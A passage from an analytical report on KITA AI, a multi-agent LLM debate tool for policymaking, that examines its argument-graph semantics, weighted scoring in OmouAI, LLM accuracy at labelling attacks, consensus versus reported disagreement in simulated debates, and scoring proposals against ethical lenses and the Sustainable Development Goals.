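| P, A, B, C | C | C, A | no change | falls |
| P, A, B, C, D | D | D, B | D, B, P | survives |

If the household has no seat on the council and no other agent makes its point, the debate is the one in the first row. The calculation is correct, but the proposal survives only because nobody made argument C. The choice of council can therefore decide the outcome, and a reader looking at the graph alone would find no sign that an argument is missing.

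In a single chain like this one, each new attack reverses the verdict on P, so the result also depends on when the debate ends. If the engine stopped after C, the plan would fail, but one more turn would save it. The published design does not specify when a debate ends, and a fixed number of rounds could decide the verdict. Users could check for this by extending a debate by a round or two and seeing whether the verdict changes.

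The agents might also miss a good objection to D. If the household's agent pointed out that early registration doesn't help a family without birth certificates, P would fail again.

### An unclear rule for survival

United Nations University states that a proposal "survives only if the contradictory arguments are aligned", and cites Dung, but "aligned" is not one of Dung's terms. It most naturally means that other arguments have defeated every objection to the proposal, as in the example. It could also mean that the agents who objected now accept the proposal. In the last row of the table, P survives under the first reading even if the driver's agent still rejects the official's reply, but not under the second. The developers call the result consensus, but under Dung's theory a proposal can survive without any agent changing its position.

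The paper also does not name the semantics, the rule for deciding which sets of arguments to accept. Dung defines several. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot be made larger and stay admissible, and a debate can have more than one. A stable extension is a set without internal conflict that attacks every argument outside it, and some debates have none.

In the fuel example, all of these rules give the same answer as the grounded extension. They differ only when attacks form a loop. If KITA AI's quoting rule were applied strictly, loops would be impossible, because an objection could quote only what was already in the transcript and every attack would therefore point to an earlier argument. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) imposes a similar restriction when it maps speeches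 in the European Parliament.

But the engine may also record a mutual attack when two arguments contradict each other. Suppose it does so for B and C, because B implies that drivers will have money in time and C implies that they won't. Suppose also that D never comes up. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and P does not survive. There are two preferred extensions, one containing B and P and the other containing C and A. A tool that accepts anything in at least one preferred extension would pass the plan, while a tool that accepts only what is in all of them would reject it.

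Rival proposals that defeat each other create the same problem, so the developers' choice of rule, which would take one sentence to state, could affect many real debates.

### OmouAI and weighted arguments

*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool in which a person argues with simulated personas about a policy. The team, which includes Georgina Curto, one of KITA AI's developers, presented it in September 2026.

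An OmouAI persona specifies three to five values, the kinds of evidence the agent accepts and how cautiously it reasons. The developers leave out other details because earlier research found that irrelevant attributes make persona instructions less effective. Besides stakeholders, users can add domain experts, who argue only from evidence, and devil's advocates, who only criticize.

When the user types an argument, a language model restates it and proposes a link to an existing argument, as an attack or as support. The user confirms or corrects the link before it enters the graph, which protects the user's own arguments from misreading. KITA AI could add a similar check by asking an official to approve the attacks that decide a verdict.

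Unlike Dung's graph, OmouAI's records support as well as attack and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The policy claim starts at a neutral 0.5. The model scores a persona's arguments, rating statements about facts or predictions by the evidence the persona finds for them, and statements about what ought to happen by how well they fit the persona's values. The score for a user's argument depends on the confidence the user reports on a five-level scale.

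A formula then turns base scores into final strengths. Users can choose between several, including one called DF-QuAD, which Cunningham and colleagues set out in full. Let *b* be an argument's base score, *a* the combined strength of its attackers and *s* the combined strength of its supporters. Then

strength = b − b × (a − s), if a is at least as large as s;

strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is larger.

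Take the fuel plan, with a base score of 0.5. The driver's objection has a strength of 0.6, and an argument from the climate group supports the plan with a strength of 0.3. The result is

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35.

The plan falls below neutral. The finance official then attacks the driver's objection with an argument of strength 0.5. The objection drops to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the support from the climate group, and the plan returns to 0.5. In Dung's system, the same reply would have removed the objection. Partial weakening often suits policy better. Paying a transfer early, for example, reduces the harm to drivers without ending it.

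Two attackers with strengths *x* and *y* have a combined strength of x + y − xy, and supporters combine in the same way. This keeps the total from exceeding 1, but repeating an argument still raises it. If the user entered the climate group's argument twice more in different words, and each version had a strength of 0.3, the combined support would be about 0.66. The plan would rise from 0.35 to 0.53 without any new reason in its favour.

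The developers say that OmouAI's formulas guarantee intuitive behaviour, such as the user's intervention always moving the verdict in the intended direction. This makes the system easy to contest, but it also lets a minister who wants a higher score get one by adding favourable arguments, which is awkward for a tool designed partly to reduce flattery of the user. KITA AI's unweighted graph avoids this weakness, since ten supporting arguments would not save a proposal from a single undefeated attack.

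### What the graph guarantees

Once the arguments, the attacks and the rule are fixed, the verdict follows by calculation, without a language model, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. If a minister asks why the fuel plan fell, the exact answer is that the driver's objection stands because the household's argument defeated the official's answer to it. A language model's own written reasons come with no guarantee that they explain its verdict, which is the best argument for including a formal layer.

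The guarantee does not cover the arguments themselves. If nearly every driver is on the register, C is false, but P is still defeated unless another agent points this out. A weighted graph has the same limitation, because a strength of 0.35 is only as reliable as the base scores that a model or a user supplied. The last version of the fuel plan survives even though it leaves the driver $10 a month worse off, because the agents debated when the transfer arrives, not whether it was large enough.

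Both teams therefore want experts to check the output. United Nations University says domain experts must interpret the reasons rather than trust them directly. An expert reading the graph should look for missing arguments as well as false ones. Missing arguments are harder to find, and the graph is little help in finding them.

### How well language models recognise an attack

The calculation also assumes that the attacks in the graph are real. Most evidence on this comes from argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text. In one common task, a model reads two passages and decides whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) treats each pair as two separate predictions, one in each direction, so a debate with 20 arguments would require 380 judgements.

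Cunningham and colleagues tested this task on 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, chose the correct label for 74% of the pairs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 68%. The human coders, who had expertise in EU politics, agreed with each other on only 76.6%. Newer models may do better, but they can improve only so much on a task where informed people so often disagree. For a policy tool, it might be more honest to mark an attack as disputed when people disagree about it than to force a yes or no.

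In a related task, the model decides whether a passage argues for or against a given thesis. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on material from debate websites. Accuracy fell to 78.0% on a collection of online comments about eight controversies, where the model could also answer that a passage contained no argument. Its most common error there was treating neutral text as an argument. The researchers suspect that telling models to find arguments makes them read too much into a passage.

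KITA AI's agents face a similar pressure because their role is to raise objections. A false attack can do more damage in the graph than in a list of comments, because one unanswered attack is enough to defeat a proposal. Pietroń and colleagues also found that models handled implicit criticism poorly and that their answers changed with the wording of the instructions. Accuracy on the online comments rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points when the researchers asked in four different ways and took the most common answer, using the model's stated confidence to break ties. A Debate Engine plugin could use the same technique.

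Some errors are easy to detect. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), researchers asked a model to label the relations between arguments in a set of debates, and 17.75% of the attacks it identified were on the speaker's own arguments. People sometimes contradict themselves, but probably not that often, and the researchers attribute the errors to the model's reliance on surface wording. When they also used the probabilities that the model assigned to each label, the share fell to 7.17%. KITA AI's engine could flag any attack by an agent on its own argument for the user to check.

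These figures probably make KITA AI's task look harder than it is. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) found that the main difficulty was locating the argumentative passages, and that classification improved substantially when the model was given the correct passages. KITA AI largely avoids this step because its agents write their proposals in Toulmin's form and quote what they attack.

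KITA AI must, however, rely on each agent to label its own argument as an objection, and the developers have not published a test of how often those labels are correct. Researchers could run a simple test by showing several people a few hundred objections from KITA AI transcripts, each next to the passage it quotes, and asking whether the objection counts against that passage.

The effect of an error depends on where it occurs in the graph. In the full fuel debate, the plan, P, survives because B attacks A and D attacks C. If the engine missed either of these attacks, the plan would fall. If it missed C's attack on B, the plan would still survive, but the minister would not learn that the plan's success depends on opening registration early.

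Even when the graph of a debate is accurate, a model's prose summary can misrepresent the balance of arguments. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude models summarise two parliamentary debates, then compared graphs of the summaries with graphs of the originals. The summaries preserved the direction of the balance, for or against, on only 19% to 53% of the provisions. One provision, on continuing a programme of better regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the original debate, indicating slight net opposition. Its strength rose to 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which kept three supporting arguments and reduced the opposition to one.

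The values are rough because Haiku also built the graphs. Still, a minister who reads only a prose summary of a KITA AI debate could miss opposition in the same way.

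## Reporting disagreement instead of seeking consensus

When a debate ends with two rival plans that both have good arguments behind them, KITA AI reports the deadlock. Most systems for simulated debate would instead take a vote or run more rounds until the agents agreed. United Nations University calls this outcome non-convergence and gives it the same standing as an agreed plan. The report should explain who holds each position, why, and what it would cost.

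### Two plans that defeat each other

Suppose the finance official's agent proposes ending the fuel subsidy now (**N**) and the taxi driver's agent proposes phasing it out over three years (**T**). The government cannot do both, so the engine records each proposal as an attack on the other.

The grounded extension, Dung's cautious rule for deciding which arguments survive, starts from arguments that nothing attacks. Here there are none, so the calculation stops at once:

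F(∅) = ∅.

Neither plan survives, yet each is defensible alone. N's only attacker is T, and N attacks T in return, so the set {N} defends itself. The same is true of {T}. The set {N, T} fails because its members attack each other, so a reader can consistently accept either plan but not both.

A single unanswered objection can turn the deadlock into a verdict. If the climate group's agent objects that three more years of subsidy would break the country's emissions pledge, and nobody answers, that objection defeats T and N survives.

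The order of the proposals could also matter. If the engine applied its quoting rule strictly, it would record only the later proposal's criticism of the earlier one, and the later proposal would survive only because it came second.

### What the agents disagree about

An empty result leaves open why the agents disagree, and the minister's next step depends on the reason.

| Source of the disagreement | Example from the fuel debate | What could settle it |
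|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many taxi drivers are on the welfare register | Checking the register against taxi licences |
| Predictions | How far fares will rise | Evidence from earlier reforms, or a model of the transport market |
| Values | Whether protecting today's incomes matters more than helping the poorest sooner | No data; somebody has to choose |
| Prompts | The driver's agent rejects every offer because its instructions tell it to hold firm | Running the debate again with different instructions |

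A dispute can have several of these sources. For example, the official's agent may expect fares to rise by 5% while the driver's agent expects 20%. A user can give both agents the same forecast and run the debate again. If the dispute ends, it was about predictions. If the driver's agent still wants three years, the cause is more likely to be values, the prompts, or the driver's interest in cheap petrol.

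Values and prompts are hard to separate in KITA AI because the Agent Builder or the user selects each persona's value system. An agent instructed to maximise total welfare will disagree with one that puts the worst off first. The two theories do conflict, but the debate is not evidence that real officials and drivers are split between them.

A debate can fail to converge even when nobody disagrees. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes. The agents reached no decision in 59% of cases, because they often voted for everything and produced ties. A report on a deadlock should therefore show that the agents oppose each other's plans.

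### Debate as a way to find the right answer

Multi-agent debate began as a method for improving accuracy. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% on arithmetic, and from 77% to 85% on school maths problems. On a problem about a chest of gems, one agent answered 225, then 560, before accepting the other agent's correct answer of 595.

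When agents disagree about an arithmetic problem, at least one of them is wrong, so it made sense to continue the debate until they agreed, which they almost always did. Du and colleagues found the agents rather agreeable and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Prompts that encouraged agents to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Later work raised doubts about how much debate contributed. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers, using five agents on seven benchmarks.

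| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

They explain this with a model in which an agent gives a weight to each possible answer, and every answer it reads from a peer adds one to the matching weight. Say an agent gives a weight of 3 to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads one answer from a peer that is right with the same probability, 0.6. Its belief rises to 4/6 if the peer is right and falls to 3/6 if the peer is wrong. On average, it becomes

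0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Under this model, a particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but debating doesn't help on average. The model assumes that agents respond to their peers' answers and not to the quality of the reasoning behind them. This may underestimate stronger language models, although the average accuracy of the small ones in the experiments did stay roughly flat from round to round.

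Kaesberg and colleagues compared ways of ending a debate among three agents with expert personas. Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks and 2.8 points lower on knowledge tasks. But two-thirds of the gain on reasoning tasks came from a set of murder mysteries on which the small model had trouble following the instructions for consensus, and a gain that large did not recur with a bigger model.

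United Nations University says this research resolves disagreement by majority vote. That description is loose, since the agents in the original study revised their answers until they agreed, and Kaesberg's team tested consensus as well as voting. But the studies support the developers' reluctance to rely on agreement, because agents can agree without getting closer to the truth.

They also raise the question of whether KITA AI needs the debate at all. A researcher could test this by asking each persona separately for its position, reasons and likely objections, and then checking what the debate adds.

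### Statements that a group can endorse

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to find agreement among people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the participants. They rank those drafts and criticise the winner, which the system then revises.

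Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time over those of human mediators, who had some training but were not professionals. In one set of groups, the share in which everybody took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussions to 38.6% afterwards. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer to agreement.

United Nations University contrasts KITA AI with this system, which it says aligns with majority views. The results only partly support that description. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. Participants' own views did shift towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

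A statement that everybody can endorse may be vague. The driver and the finance official could both accept that the subsidy should end in a way that protects poor households, but this leaves out the date, which they disagree about. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a discussion without agreeing with all of it, which they call "settled disagreement". A group statement could record that everyone supports the transfers and that opinion is split on the date, which is close to what KITA AI aims to report. The Habermas Machine has the advantage that real people wrote the opinions and endorsed the result.

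### Simulated ethicists and agents for individuals

ADEPT resembles KITA AI more closely, since its debaters are all personas. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used it to simulate a debate on how an English health system should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Six personas, all running on OpenAI's o3 model, made opening statements and rebuttals and then voted secretly on four fixed policies. Zohny then reran the debate with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in place of a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist.

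Both panels voted 4–2 to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a weighted lottery, but the coalitions differed. Three of the four personas that sat on both panels changed their votes. The abstract gives the number as four, but the vote tables show that the disability-rights advocate voted the same way twice. The nurse and the consequentialist at first wanted to let hospitals move a ventilator to a patient with a better chance, but both joined the majority on the panel with the legal adviser.

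The consequentialist first calculated that moving ventilators would save six to nine more people. In the second debate it added the harm from lost public trust, lawsuits and staff trauma, and reached the opposite conclusion. Zohny finds this suspiciously convenient, because nothing explains where the new figures came from. Each panel was also run only once, so a rerun with the same members might have produced different votes. And the identical result could reflect a tendency in o3 to favour policies that sound fair.

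Agents can also represent particular people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that interview a person about an AI policy question and then argue on that person's behalf in a group, while another agent drafts the policy. In the first experiment, 1,000 groups of agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

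The researchers then had groups divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. This produced more disagreement, and it also let them measure each agent's influence by comparing the shares its persona wanted (*p*) with the shares the group chose (*g*):

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|).

If a persona wants shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

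Across 5,947 of these debates, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Numbers at least make a demand more precise, but none of the other factors improves an argument. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

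Finally, 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Ratings averaged 7.6 when people personally joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent in their place, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". The same could happen to a KITA AI persona, with no person there to notice.

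### The argument for reporting disagreement

The case for KITA AI's approach runs roughly as follows:

1. A process that aims for a single recommendation can erase the interests of a minority.
2. Policymakers need the reasons behind each position, as well as the position with the most support.
3. Conflicts among the agents correspond to conflicts that the policy would meet in the real world.
4. An unresolved conflict among the agents is therefore useful to a policymaker.

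The developers argue for the first two premises. They leave the third unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The first premise is true of majority voting. Five of the six council members might back an immediate end to the subsidy with a $15 transfer, and a 5–1 tally would not show that the unregistered household gets nothing. But the premise is not true of every procedure that seeks agreement. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, and a unanimity rule would give the household a veto.

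Some evidence suggests that seeking common ground can harm a discussion. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students discuss Dutch climate policies in groups of four. More participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned when an AI looked for common ground than when an AI introduced missing viewpoints. The experiment had only eight sessions, so its result justifies caution but little more. Reporting a minority's objection does not protect the minority either, because a minister can read the objection and still go ahead with the policy.

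The second premise is stronger. ADEPT's two panels produced the same vote tally, but only the second had a legal adviser, who argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing a ventilator just to give it to somebody else. A hospital board would want to check that claim however the vote went.

The minister still has to pick a date for ending the subsidy, and a list of conflicts doesn't settle which, but a report can also include points of agreement. If the council is split on the date but unanimous that transfers must start before the subsidy ends, the minister can begin work on the transfers.

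The third premise is the weakest, because simulated agents can agree too easily in some set-ups and clash too easily in others.

### Agents that agree too easily

In the study by Kaesberg and colleagues, agents that had to reach consensus did so after an average of 1.42 rounds. They often improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. The 1,000 immediate agreements on rules for AI swarms look similar, though the topic may not have divided the personas. Anthis and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views as they debated, and a 2025 study in which groups of agents developed biases that no member had alone.

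This is a serious problem for KITA AI because all the personas on a council may run on one model. The driver's agent could accept a transfer that real drivers would reject, and the report would show no conflict.

The developers can reply that KITA AI uses the argument graph to calculate which arguments survive, and does not ask the agents whether they agree. This helps only if the agents keep arguing. An agreeable agent may raise fewer objections or leave one unanswered, and the engine would record its silence as a concession.

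Independent first drafts are a better remedy. Kaesberg and colleagues improved accuracy on a reasoning test by 3.3% when each agent wrote an answer before reading the others'. The gain was 7.4% when agents saw only each other's latest solutions and could not discuss them. The final answers also became less alike. Telling agents to be more critical gave no reliable gain. A Debate Engine plugin could collect a proposal from every persona before showing any of them the others' proposals.

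An operator could also run the personas on different models, which OpenRouter makes easy. But if the official's agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and the driver's on Mistral Large, the official might win just because of the difference in models. Rotating the models among the personas over several runs would reduce this advantage.

### Conflict that the prompts create

Agents told to defend a persona may also exaggerate a conflict. Du and colleagues could lengthen a debate just by rewording a prompt. In the ventilator debate, the Kantian rejected the lottery because it gave some patients extra tickets, and Zohny suspects that a person in a real negotiation might have been more flexible. In work for Pew, Smith also found that synthetic survey respondents exaggerate the differences between groups.

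A minister who believed such a report might abandon a good plan for fear of a strike, even though a slightly larger transfer would have satisfied the drivers.

Defenders of the tool can answer that a false alarm does less harm than a surprise. That is reasonable where checking is easy, as with the drivers, whose association a minister can call, but it is harder to find out what unregistered households think.

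Repeated runs would help here. Suppose that the conflict over the date appears in 18 of 20 runs when the agents have instructions to hold firm, but in only 3 of 20 when they have instructions to cooperate. The prompts would then explain most of it. If it appears in 17 of 20 runs either way, the tone of the instructions is not the cause, though the value systems in the personas still could be. (These counts are invented.)

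The budget experiment suggests a more natural way to bring out disagreement. Most policies have limited budgets, and agents can easily agree on a vague plan until they have to say who gets less. KITA AI could require every proposal to name a date, an amount and a source of money. Any resulting conflict would be more informative than one between agents told to be stubborn.

### Officials who already have a favourite

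A report with several defensible positions lets an official choose the one they already held. A finance minister who wanted to end the subsidy immediately and a colleague who wanted the three-year phase-out could each truthfully announce that their plan had withstood debate in a UN tool.

No published study has tested how officials use KITA AI's reports. In the student experiment, participants who heard missing viewpoints mostly kept their original positions. They were less likely than other participants to move further in their group's direction, but no more likely to move against it. Officials might also read the opposing case without changing their minds.

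A single recommendation would not solve this problem, because an official could change the inputs and rerun the debate until the preferred plan won. A report of the disagreement at least records the objections alongside the plan, which makes it harder for a minister to claim later that nobody foresaw them. But this works only if other people can see the report, so a ministry that cites one debate should publish the transcripts of all its runs, including those that went against its plan.

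## Judging proposals by development goals and ethical traditions

KITA AI's Report Engine can produce several reports on one finished transcript, each using a different value system to judge the proposals, such as the Sustainable Development Goals or an established philosophical tradition. Because the reports cover the same arguments, any difference in their verdicts comes from the value system or from chance variation in the language model's output. Running each report twice would help to tell these apart.

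A lens can overlap with the value systems of the personas. An agent told to maximise total welfare will probably propose plans that score well under a lens that measures total welfare, so a high score there is weak support for the plan.

### Two lenses on one fuel plan

Suppose that three groups of equal size and equal income have a stake in the fuel subsidy. The government can end it now or choose a slower plan, with these effects on incomes:

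| Group | End the subsidy now | Slower plan |
|---|---|---|
| Smallholders | +6% | +1% |
| Market traders | +2% | +1% |
| Taxi drivers | −3% | +1% |
| Sum of the changes | +5 | +3 |
| Worst change for any group | −3% | +1% |

A utilitarian would add up everyone's gains and losses. With income as a stand-in for well-being, ending the subsidy now wins by 5 to 3. Another approach could follow the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off members of society. The slower plan wins under that approach because every group gains at least 1%, while ending the subsidy now costs drivers 3%.

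A policymaker who sees both reports learns that the choice depends on how much weight the drivers should get. If their gains and losses count *w* times as much as other people's, the plans tie when

6 + 2 − 3w = 1 + 1 + w,

which gives w = 1.5. Anyone who would give the drivers more weight than that should prefer the slower plan.

The two verdicts suggest a third plan. If the government ended the subsidy now and moved four points of the smallholders' gain to the drivers, the changes would be +2, +2 and +1. No group would do worse than under the slower plan, two would do better, and the total would still be 5. This assumes that the ministry can find and pay the drivers at low cost, which is doubtful if many are not on the welfare register.

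The verdicts also depend on details that the name of a lens does not settle, such as the groups' incomes. Both verdicts reverse if the percentages stay the same but the smallholders earn $100 a month, the traders $150 and the drivers $200. Ending the subsidy then changes their incomes by +$6, +$3 and −$6, a total of $3. The slower plan adds $1, $1.50 and $2, a total of $4.50, so it wins on total gain. A lens that puts the poorest first would favour ending the subsidy now, because the smallholders are the poorest group and would have $106, compared with $101 under the slower plan.

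A report should therefore show its calculation, including whether "worst-off" means the poorest group or the group that loses most. This is harder for traditions that have no method for calculating a score. A South African ministry, for example, might want a lens based on ubuntu, an ethic centred on a person's ties to the community. A language model can write a sensible paragraph about what ubuntu implies for taxi drivers, but the tradition provides no way to decide whether the fuel plan should score 6 or 8.

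United Nations University promises diverse regional ethical and conceptual frameworks, but does not specify who selects them for each debate. If officials can choose after reading the transcript, they can run ten reports and publish the most favourable one. A parliamentary committee could prevent this by fixing the list of frameworks before the debate starts. It could also let the drivers' association or a food bank add one.

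### From 17 goals to 234 indicators

The SDG lens looks more objective than an ethical tradition because official indicators track each goal's targets. For example, Goal 1 is to end poverty, and its target 1.1 is to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030. The United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* tracks that target by the share of people living below the international poverty line.

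The Sustainable Development Goals have 169 targets. The current list has 251 indicators, but only 234 are different because 13 appear under two or three targets, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators*. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment 2026* (2026) reports that statisticians can assess 139 of the targets at the global level and lack enough data or analysis for the other 30. A small country may have larger gaps.

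One target under Goal 12, on responsible consumption and production, applies directly to the fuel plan. The UN asks governments to phase out wasteful fossil-fuel subsidies in a way that protects the poor. The target's indicator measures the size of the subsidies relative to the economy, so it would improve as soon as the subsidy ended, even if no transfer reached a poor family. A Report Engine that used only this indicator would not assess whether the plan protected the poor.

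Under the framework, countries should break down indicators, where relevant, by characteristics such as income, sex, disability and location. This could show that a policy hurts rural women even as the national average improves. Welfare registration is not one of the named characteristics, though countries may add others.

The framework also provides no way to combine the results. The UN Statistics Division's *Note to the reader* (2026) describes all goals and targets as "equally important", but a single score cannot weight both equally because some goals have more targets than others. Goal 17, on partnerships, has 19 targets, and Goal 7, on energy, has five. Weighting every target equally gives partnerships almost four times the weight of energy, while weighting every goal equally gives each energy target almost four times the weight of a partnership target. A report that lists results goal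 by goal avoids this choice and lets the minister decide how to weigh them.

### How progress on one goal affects another

Researchers often rate conflicts between goals on a scale that Måns Nilsson and two colleagues proposed in 2016. Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals*, define it for pairs of targets:

| Score | Name | Effect of progress on one target |
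|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | automatically delivers progress on the other |
| +2 | Reinforcing | makes progress on the other easier |
| +1 | Enabling | creates conditions for progress on the other |
| 0 | Consistent | has no significant effect on the other |
| −1 | Constraining | limits the options for reaching the other |
| −2 | Counteracting | makes progress on the other harder |
| −3 | Cancelling | automatically harms the other |

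The scores are ordered categories, so a −2 is worse than a −1 but not necessarily twice as bad, and a +2 on health does not cancel a −2 on poverty.

A score also applies in only one direction and depends on circumstances. Electricity at home helps children study, for example, but better education does not directly bring electricity. Nilsson and colleagues point out that a new energy policy can work against the goal of ending poverty if its costs fall mainly on the poor. Cutting fuel subsidies might therefore score −2 on reducing poverty if transfers arrive late, and +1 if they arrive early and exceed the rise in fares. Critics of the scale have questioned the assumptions behind such scores. The researchers accept that assumptions determine the result and conclude that analysts must state them openly.

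Rating every pair is impractical, since 169 targets make 169 × 168 = 28,392 directed pairs. *Linkages between the Sustainable Development Goals and health in Somalia* describes a two-day meeting in Mogadishu in 2021, where 35 people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed how progress on one goal would affect another in Somalia. They used 16 goals, which make 240 directed pairs. This was quicker, but a single goal can contain conflicting aims. Goal 7 covers both cheap energy and clean energy, and the fuel subsidy helps with the first but hinders the second.

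Other researchers look for interactions in statistics. *A Network-Based Framework to Identify Synergies and Trade offs among SDG Indicators* (2026) adds up the strength of each indicator's positive and negative links within a country. An indicator counts as synergy-dominated if positive links make up at least half of the total. *Synergies, Trade-offs, and Structural Pathways* (2026) applies a similar method to India, using correlations between one indicator and later values of another. Trade-offs dominated every indicator it studied under Goal 12 and Goal 13 (climate action).

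*Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* (2026) found 84 directed links between goals, 40 of them synergies and 44 trade-offs. It describes poverty and inequality as goals that reinforce each other, but also reports that gains on inequality tend to precede slower progress on poverty. It can therefore be hard to tell even whether a link is a synergy or a trade-off. The links are also correlations over time, so they do not establish that ending a subsidy would cause the change they suggest. They are better used to choose questions for the council, such as how the fuel plan would affect inequality, than to score its answers.

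### Three kinds of number

United Nations University advertises that KITA AI "Quantifies Real-World SDG Trade-offs". A number in a report could come from three very different places:

| Kind of number | Example | How a user could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | A household survey finds that 12% of families live in extreme poverty | Look at who was in the survey and how the statisticians ran it |
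| Output of a tested model | A transport model predicts that fares will rise by 8% | Compare the model's earlier predictions with what happened |
| Score from a language model | After reading the debate, the model gives the plan 7 out of 10 on Goal 1 | Rerun the report and ask experts to score the same plan |

The Contextualizer may find measured outcomes online that describe the situation before the reform. But nobody can measure the effects of a plan that no government has carried out, so KITA AI needs a model or a score for those.

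The optional Simulator module supplies a model. The developers call the module highly domain-specific and list systems from other groups as plausible plugins. A model of bus and taxi fares cannot predict hospital waiting times, so each policy area needs its own model, and often each country does too. The operator would also have to connect each model to KITA AI and check its predictions. The developers have published no accuracy figures for any simulator inside the tool.

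Most users will therefore probably get scores that a language model assigns after reading the transcript, perhaps next to some measured background figures. The published descriptions do not specify the scores' scale, whether they apply to goals, targets or indicators, or how much they vary between runs. They also do not specify whether reports label each number as a measurement or a model's judgement. Without such labels, a minister could easily mistake a score of 7 for a statistic, because it appears under a goal that has official statistics.

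### How well language models score texts against the goals

Identifying which goal a text is about is the easier part. *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.0, a model from 2023, to assign goals to documents that experts had already labelled. About 80% of the goals the model detected matched the experts' choices, though it found Goal 1 too often and Goal 17 too rarely. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) had four open models label the same 500 research papers. All four linked the papers most often to Goal 9, on industry and innovation. But some models found mentions of social impact and similar themes more readily than others, so a plan's score could rise just because the operator switched models.

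A topic label does not indicate whether a plan helps or harms. In *Polarity Detection of Sustainable Development Goals in News Text*, Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could tell the difference, using 576 passages that human annotators had marked as describing progress on a goal, regression from it or neither. The best model without extra training, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 61.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 38%. Extra training on examples labelled by other models raised the best result only to 62.0%, though it made the models less likely to confuse progress with regression.

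Phi-4 misclassified 110 of the 219 neutral passages as progress and only 42 as regression. A similar bias would inflate scores in KITA AI, where agents write proposals to persuade and many sentences describe good intentions. Cadeddu and colleagues counted an intention to make progress as positive. That is reasonable for sorting news, but a promise to pay transfers early does not itself reduce poverty. They also mention earlier work on national SDG reports, which found that the tone of the reports mostly did not match the official indicators.

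The tested models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would probably do better. Human annotators did not fully agree on the task either, with agreement between pairs ranging from 58% to 96%.

Trade-offs between goals are another difficulty, because researchers can define them wrongly. Larosa and colleagues instructed Gemini using a sentence about climate change increasing poverty as an example of a trade-off between climate action and ending poverty. But if climate change makes people poorer, acting on it should help to reduce poverty, so the two goals support each other.

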